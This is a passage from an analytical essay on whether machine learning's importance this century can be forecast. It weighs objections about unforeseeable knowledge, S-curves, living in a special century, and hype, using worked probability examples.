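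These cases can't give a success rate for AI forecasts, because people remember them for being striking. They do show that no simple correction works. Adding twenty years to every prediction about AI would have improved Simon's forecast of a chess champion but made the 2022 forecasts even worse.

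## Objections in principle to predicting a century ahead

Practice might help forecasters with a poor record, but some critics think it can't help with a forecast for 2100, because nobody can foresee new knowledge, because trends end, or because people overrate their own times. These objections often hold against some claim, but usually one bolder than the prediction that machine learning will be a major development of the century.

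### Knowledge that nobody has yet

The philosopher Karl Popper made the best-known objection in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and that nobody can predict by scientific methods how knowledge will grow, so nobody can predict the course of history. The second premise is nearly a logical truth, since anyone who could state today exactly what physicists will discover in 2080 would already have discovered it. Alasdair MacIntyre, in *After Virtue* (1981), gives the example of someone in the Stone Age who predicts that the wheel will be invented within ten years. To explain what a wheel is, the forecaster has to describe a rim, spokes and a hub, which amounts to inventing it.

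This argument seems to apply easily to machine learning. The field's effects in 2070 will depend on methods and uses that nobody has thought of, just as nobody in 1967 could have described a language model.

But people can often predict that a discovery will come without knowing what it will be. When the Human Genome Project began in 1990, its planners expected to sequence the genome in about fifteen years, and it took thirteen. They couldn't know the sequence in advance, but they knew roughly how to get it. Researchers' forecasts of when power stations would run on nuclear fusion have been less accurate. Popper himself accepted that his argument rules out predicting history only to the extent that new knowledge shapes it.

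A broad claim also requires much less foresight than a narrow one. Suppose machine learning has twenty possible uses, any of which would make it a major development, and each has a 10% chance of succeeding. A forecaster who predicts that a particular use will succeed will probably be wrong. But if the uses succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%.

The twenty uses probably aren't independent. Suppose there is a 30% chance of an obstacle that would stop all of them, such as a lasting ban. Each use must then have a 1 in 7 chance without the obstacle to keep its 10% chance overall. The chance of at least one success is 0.7 × (1 − (6/7)^20) ≈ 67%. Having many uses still helps a great deal, but it can't raise that chance above 70%.

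Some people have taken this reply too far. As Fisher and Severini recount, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote in 1983 about a technological singularity, a point at which progress runs beyond human control or understanding. He thought people could be more certain that it would happen than how, and that the technical details weren't important. But the details are important for a claim like that, because a singularity is one extreme outcome and may depend on discoveries that turn out to be impossible.

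Popper's argument is strongest against the claim that machine learning will be the *most* important development of the century, because that means comparing it with inventions nobody can describe yet. It also counts against precise dates for AGI, if AGI needs new ideas. It is much weaker against the claim that machine learning will be a major development, because that forecast is partly about how widely people will use existing methods, and the argument doesn't apply to existing knowledge.

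### Exponentials and S-curves

Forecasters who can't foresee discoveries often extend a trend instead, and critics reply that every trend bends eventually. The difficulty is that a trend about to bend can look just like one that will continue. Take a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year, which is exponential growth. The simplest S-curve, called a logistic curve, begins in almost the same way:

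y = K/(1 + (K − 1)/2^t)

Here t is the number of years and K is the ceiling.

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 100,000 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 32 | 32.0 | 31.0 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,014 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 24,681 | 970 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 91,293 | 999 |

If measurements are typically off by 5%, nobody could tell the three columns apart at year 5. At year 10 the ceiling of 1,000 is obvious, but the other two columns still differ by only 1%. By year 20 those two differ by a factor of more than 11.

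As the table shows, a logistic curve at 3% of its ceiling is about 3% below the exponential, and at 10% of its ceiling it is about 10% below. Good data can therefore show that a ceiling isn't close, but they can't rule out a more distant one. METR's time horizons have doubled about eight times, from 3.5 minutes to at least 16 hours. If their ceiling were one working month (about 167 hours), a system at 16 hours would be only about 10% below an unbroken exponential, and METR's measurements are too noisy to reveal a gap of that size.

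Estimating a ceiling too early can go just as badly. In 2005 the physicist Theodore Modis fitted an S-curve to the growth of internet use and expected it to level off at around 72%. Fisher and Severini put use in the United States at about 92% and still rising. Modis had said his figure was notional rather than scientific, but this should have been an easy case because the ceiling was known to be no higher than 100%. Smartphones probably explain part of the error, since they brought in people who had never wanted a computer and started a new rise after the first had slowed.

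Ray Kurzweil's theory of accelerating progress depends on successions like this. He calls the overall pattern the law of accelerating returns, traces it back to the Big Bang, and expects human and machine intelligence to merge in the mid-2040s. Much of his data came from Modis, who thinks that anything subject to competition meets a limit, and that Kurzweil has mistaken the middle of one large S-curve for an exponential. Kurzweil answers that they disagree only about how long the levelling off will take.

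If this answer means they disagree only about when the curve will bend, Kurzweil needs a reason to think it will bend after the 2040s, and the past curve can't provide one. Successor technologies also don't always arrive on time, as Robert Gordon's example of airliner speeds shows.

Modis's position has a similar weakness. Fisher and Severini point out that an S-curve suits a percentage of the population, which has a natural maximum, but the history of technology has no known maximum. Anyone who fits an S-curve to that history therefore assumes the limit they are trying to find.

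For a forecast of importance, the level at which a trend flattens matters more than the fact that it flattens. The share of homes with electricity followed an S-curve and stopped near 100%, which did not make electricity less important. Flattening trends are a serious problem for forecasts of explosive growth, which depend on very fast progress continuing for decades. But machine learning could be a major development even if its abilities levelled off in the 2030s, provided they were high enough to be useful in most industries.

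### The odds against living in a special century

In *The Temporal Copernican Principle*, the essayist Freddie deBoer argues that people should be extremely sceptical of any claim that they live in a particularly important time. He supposes that humanity will last about 300,000 years. A 100-year life covers 0.033% of that (he mistakenly writes 0.33%), so it would be a remarkable coincidence if the most important period fell within it. He adds that people tend to think their own times are special because they think they themselves are special. He accepts that someone could live in a special time, but says that claiming so would require extraordinary evidence.

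In Astral Codex Ten's *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, the blogger Scott Alexander replies that what one should count depends on the event. The chance of an asteroid strike doesn't depend on how many people are alive, so one should count years. The greatest playwright in history is more likely to live when there are more people, so one should count people. For inventions, Alexander thinks it is best to count economic and technological progress.

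The choice makes a large difference. The first two rows below use deBoer's figures. The next two use Alexander's estimate that world output tripled during deBoer's life so far, from about $40 trillion to $120 trillion. The last row assumes, for illustration, that research effort has always grown by 4% a year. In that case, about 81% of all the research ever done (1 − 1.04^(−43)) took place in the last 43 years, roughly deBoer's age at the time.

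| What one counts | Share that falls within one lifetime |
|---|---|
| Years | 0.03% |
| People | 7% |
| Growth in output, with every doubling counted equally | about 20% |
| Growth in output, in dollars | about 66% |
| Research effort | about 81% |

Counting research effort surely goes too far, because it gives almost no weight to farming or the wheel. Alexander prefers to count doublings. After checking this against productivity figures, he estimates a 15% chance that the greatest technological advance so far came in deBoer's lifetime. Since there have been two changes on the scale of the agricultural and industrial revolutions, he doubles this to roughly a 30% chance of another within a lifetime.

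The 30% is very rough. Counting doublings gives 20% only if total output has grown about 240-fold since the count began. Someone who starts with five million people producing $500 each, perhaps around 10,000 BC, gets 48,000-fold growth and a share of about 10%. Alexander says that observation should easily override such a prior (a probability set before looking at the particular evidence). His criticism of counting years is much stronger than his own number. DeBoer's essay even contains a counterexample to that method, since he considers the inventions of about 1830 to 1970, a period covering less than 0.05% of his 300,000 years, immensely more consequential than recent ones.

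The philosopher William MacAskill makes a more careful case in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020). He asks whether people alive today are among the most influential who will ever live, where influence means how much good someone can expect to do by spending a given sum directly instead of investing it. If a trillion trillion people are yet to come, the chance that a random person is among the million most influential is one in a million trillion. If a hundred trillion are, it is one in 100 million. Raising the second chance to one in ten would take evidence some 10 million times more likely to appear if the claim were true than if it were false. That ratio is about 3 for a medical trial that barely reaches the usual standard of statistical significance.

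MacAskill also finds the conclusion "fishy", and compares it to seeing a pack of cards dealt in perfect order. Anyone who saw that should suspect that the pack had not been shuffled, and anyone who concludes that they live at the turning point of history should similarly suspect their reasoning. He gives the example of Li Si, who urged the ruler of Qin to conquer the rival Chinese states because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". Qin unified China in 221 BC, so the moment was important, but Li Si was probably wrong about how rare such moments are.

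Andreas Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, replies that MacAskill assumes a vast future population. Many people think the present is important because humanity might not survive it. If N is the number of people to come, in millions, the prior should be the average of 1/N, which can be very different from 1 divided by the average N. Suppose there is a 10% chance that today's 7.7 billion people are the last. That possibility alone contributes 0.1 × 1/7,700, or one in 77,000, to the prior, which is more than ten trillion times MacAskill's lowest figure.

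Mogensen's arithmetic is right, and it rules out the most extreme version of the argument. But one in 77,000 is still a small probability, and raising it to one in ten would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 8,600.

MacAskill's other argument is that people can do more good as knowledge improves, so later generations should have more influence. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, and would have done better to leave any charitable money to people today. Mogensen points out that if this is true, people today are the most influential so far, which is the kind of claim that MacAskill's first argument gives reason to distrust.

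MacAskill's argument has little bearing on machine learning's importance, because he is measuring what a donor can achieve. A technology could transform the century and still leave donors with few useful ways to influence it. His argument applies better to Karnofsky's claim that this is the most important century of all. MacAskill does not dismiss AI, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) discusses the possibility of a century's progress within a decade.

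The defence begins with economic growth. Karnofsky observes in *This Can't Go On* that the world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for generations, and that this can't last another 10,000 years. At 2% a year, output after 8,200 years would be 1.02^8200 ≈ 3 × 10^70 times today's, which is more than the number of atoms in the galaxy. In *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, he responds to readers who objected that creative people could keep making life better without using more material. Their point is fair for a century or two of growth, but over 8,200 years people would have to get more value from each atom than they now get from the entire world economy.

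Fast growth must therefore be a brief episode in any long human history, and everyone alive now is living through it. In Cold Takes, Karnofsky adds that even people who expect humanity to take 100,000 years to spread through the galaxy place themselves at the start of something extraordinary, because 100,000 years is too short to see on a timeline of the galaxy's history.

This is a good answer to deBoer, but it is much better evidence that our era is special than that our century is. If fast growth began around 1800 and must end within the next 8,200 years, the era could last about 84 centuries. With nothing else to go on, the chance that ours is the decisive century is about 1.2%. MacAskill, who considers fast growth the strongest argument against his view, makes the same criticism. Justifying a much higher figure requires evidence about AI itself.

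The forecast that machine learning will be a major development doesn't depend on this century being special. Each recent century has produced several major technologies, so someone who takes deBoer's advice and treats this century as ordinary should expect it to produce several more.

### Hype and self-fulfilling forecasts

People who forecast enormous change often gain from it. DeBoer accuses the historian Yuval Noah Harari of making a career of announcing imminent upheavals in terms too vague to prove wrong. The heads of AI companies have far more money at stake, since a grand forecast can attract investors, customers and staff.

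Suppose a company head would make a grand forecast with 95% probability if it were true and 80% probability if it were false. A listener who starts at 50% should then move only to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 54%. For an expert with nothing to gain, those probabilities might be 80% and 20%, and the listener should move to 80%. The company head's forecast is very weak evidence, but it doesn't lower the listener's estimate below 50%. Thomas Edison had every reason to exaggerate the future of electricity and was right about its importance, while Lewis Strauss, who also had an interest in promoting nuclear power, was wrong to predict electricity "too cheap to meter".

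Sceptics have motives too, because readers enjoy seeing hype debunked. Some accusations are harder to assign to one side. Marc Andreessen, who invests in AI companies, has said that some people who warn about AI's dangers run companies that would profit from regulation, because it would keep out competitors. Counting motives soon stops being useful, and it is better to look for evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's word, such as blind tests.

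Hype can also influence people who have no money at stake. Fisher and Severini give the example of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), in which Bostrom rejected Kurzweil's and Vinge's arguments and relied on surveys of experts instead. About 68% of the respondents to one survey came from conferences that the surveyors had run themselves, and Fisher and Severini suspect that many of these experts had absorbed the arguments Bostrom was trying to avoid. They can't show how many had, but the possibility is a good reason not to count such a survey as independent support.

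A forecast can also change what it predicts. After Gordon Moore predicted in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling, chip makers came to use the trend as a timetable for their research. Pessimism can have the same effect. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill gave the British government a damning report on AI research, and officials cut funding for much of that research, which slowed progress in Britain further.

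Fisher and Severini think belief in AGI is contributing to a race of this kind. Companies and governments that consider AGI inevitable want to build it first, and their spending makes it more likely. They write that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

Forecasters can allow for their forecast's influence on the outcome if they know roughly how large it is. Suppose the true chance that machine learning has a major effect is 0.3 + 0.4p, where p is the probability that forecasters announce, because a higher p attracts more money. If they announce 90%, the true chance becomes 66%, and if they announce 10%, it becomes 34%. If they announce 50%, the true chance is also 50%, so the forecast is correct even though people react to it. In 1954 Herbert Simon showed that pollsters could in principle do the same for elections.

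No one knows the real formula, and the reaction could also go the other way. Alarming forecasts might lead governments to restrict machine learning so heavily that it never has the predicted effects. Funding also doesn't guarantee success, and nuclear power was funded generously for decades because of similar hopes. But if investment does help machine learning become important, the forecast will still have come true. People's reactions make the outcome less certain, particularly for forecasts of danger, but they aren't a reason to expect machine learning to be unimportant.

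### Whether new facts change minds

Fisher and Severini's main thesis is that the dispute over AI's future has little to do with the technology. They divide the participants into "transformationalists", who expect AGI to change society profoundly, and sceptics. In their view, the two camps differ in their answers to three questions:

- Can a machine be intelligent, and could people tell if it was?
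- How far ahead can anyone sensibly predict technology?
- Will new ideas overcome bottlenecks faster and faster, at a steady rate, or more and more slowly?

One objection to forecasting a century ahead is that science can't prove any forecast right, so choosing between them comes down to beliefs about history and technology. Some participants in the debate describe their own views in a similar way. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who fears that AI could destroy humanity, has attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament, and described himself as mildly depressed.

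New data has clearly narrowed some of the disagreements, so this can't be the whole story. In 2022, forecasters could reasonably disagree about whether AI would soon match the best school-age mathematicians, but that is now settled. The economist Daron Acemoglu, whom Fisher and Severini count among the sceptics, argues that a system trained on human behaviour won't do better than people where there is no good information about the right outcome. Progress in mathematics doesn't refute him, because a computer can check a proof, but it has narrowed the disagreement from machines in general to tasks that are hard to score.

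The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives a rough measure of whether opinions are converging. Among people who answered twice, the experts' average Richter level was 0.36 above the superforecasters' in 2025 and 0.17 above it in 2026. Over the same period, the gap between the experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81. New evidence may bring together people who follow it closely, or experts and superforecasters may be reading each other's arguments, and two rounds aren't enough to tell which.

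Data have also settled disputes about long-run trends. The growth figures since 2000 fit Robert Gordon's view better than that of the economists who expected computers to bring a boom like electricity's. Anyone can also check Fisher and Severini's own example by comparing Modis's 72% forecast for the internet with what happened. These disputes did involve beliefs about history, but the beliefs led to predictions that later figures could contradict.

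Fisher and Severini are right that the question about intelligence is philosophical, but it has little to do with how large machine learning's effects will be. The philosopher John Searle argued that running a program could never be enough for real understanding, and no test result would disprove his argument. A forecast of machine learning's importance doesn't have to settle this dispute, because a hospital benefits from a correct diagnosis whether or not the machine that produced it understands anything.

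Their thesis applies best to the effects of very capable AI on the economy. Economists still disagree widely about how fast output would grow if machines could do nearly all work, and those who expect bottlenecks cite different historical evidence from those who expect explosive growth. Test scores can't resolve the disagreement, because nobody has observed such an economy. Argument alone probably can't either, judging by the 2022 forecasting tournament.

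Even this dispute could narrow if such machines arrived. If machines did almost all research and office work cheaply, and the leading economies were still growing by about 2% a year a decade later, people who expected explosive growth would have to explain what was holding it back. If growth had instead reached 10% and was still rising, people who expected bottlenecks would have to explain why growth was so fast.
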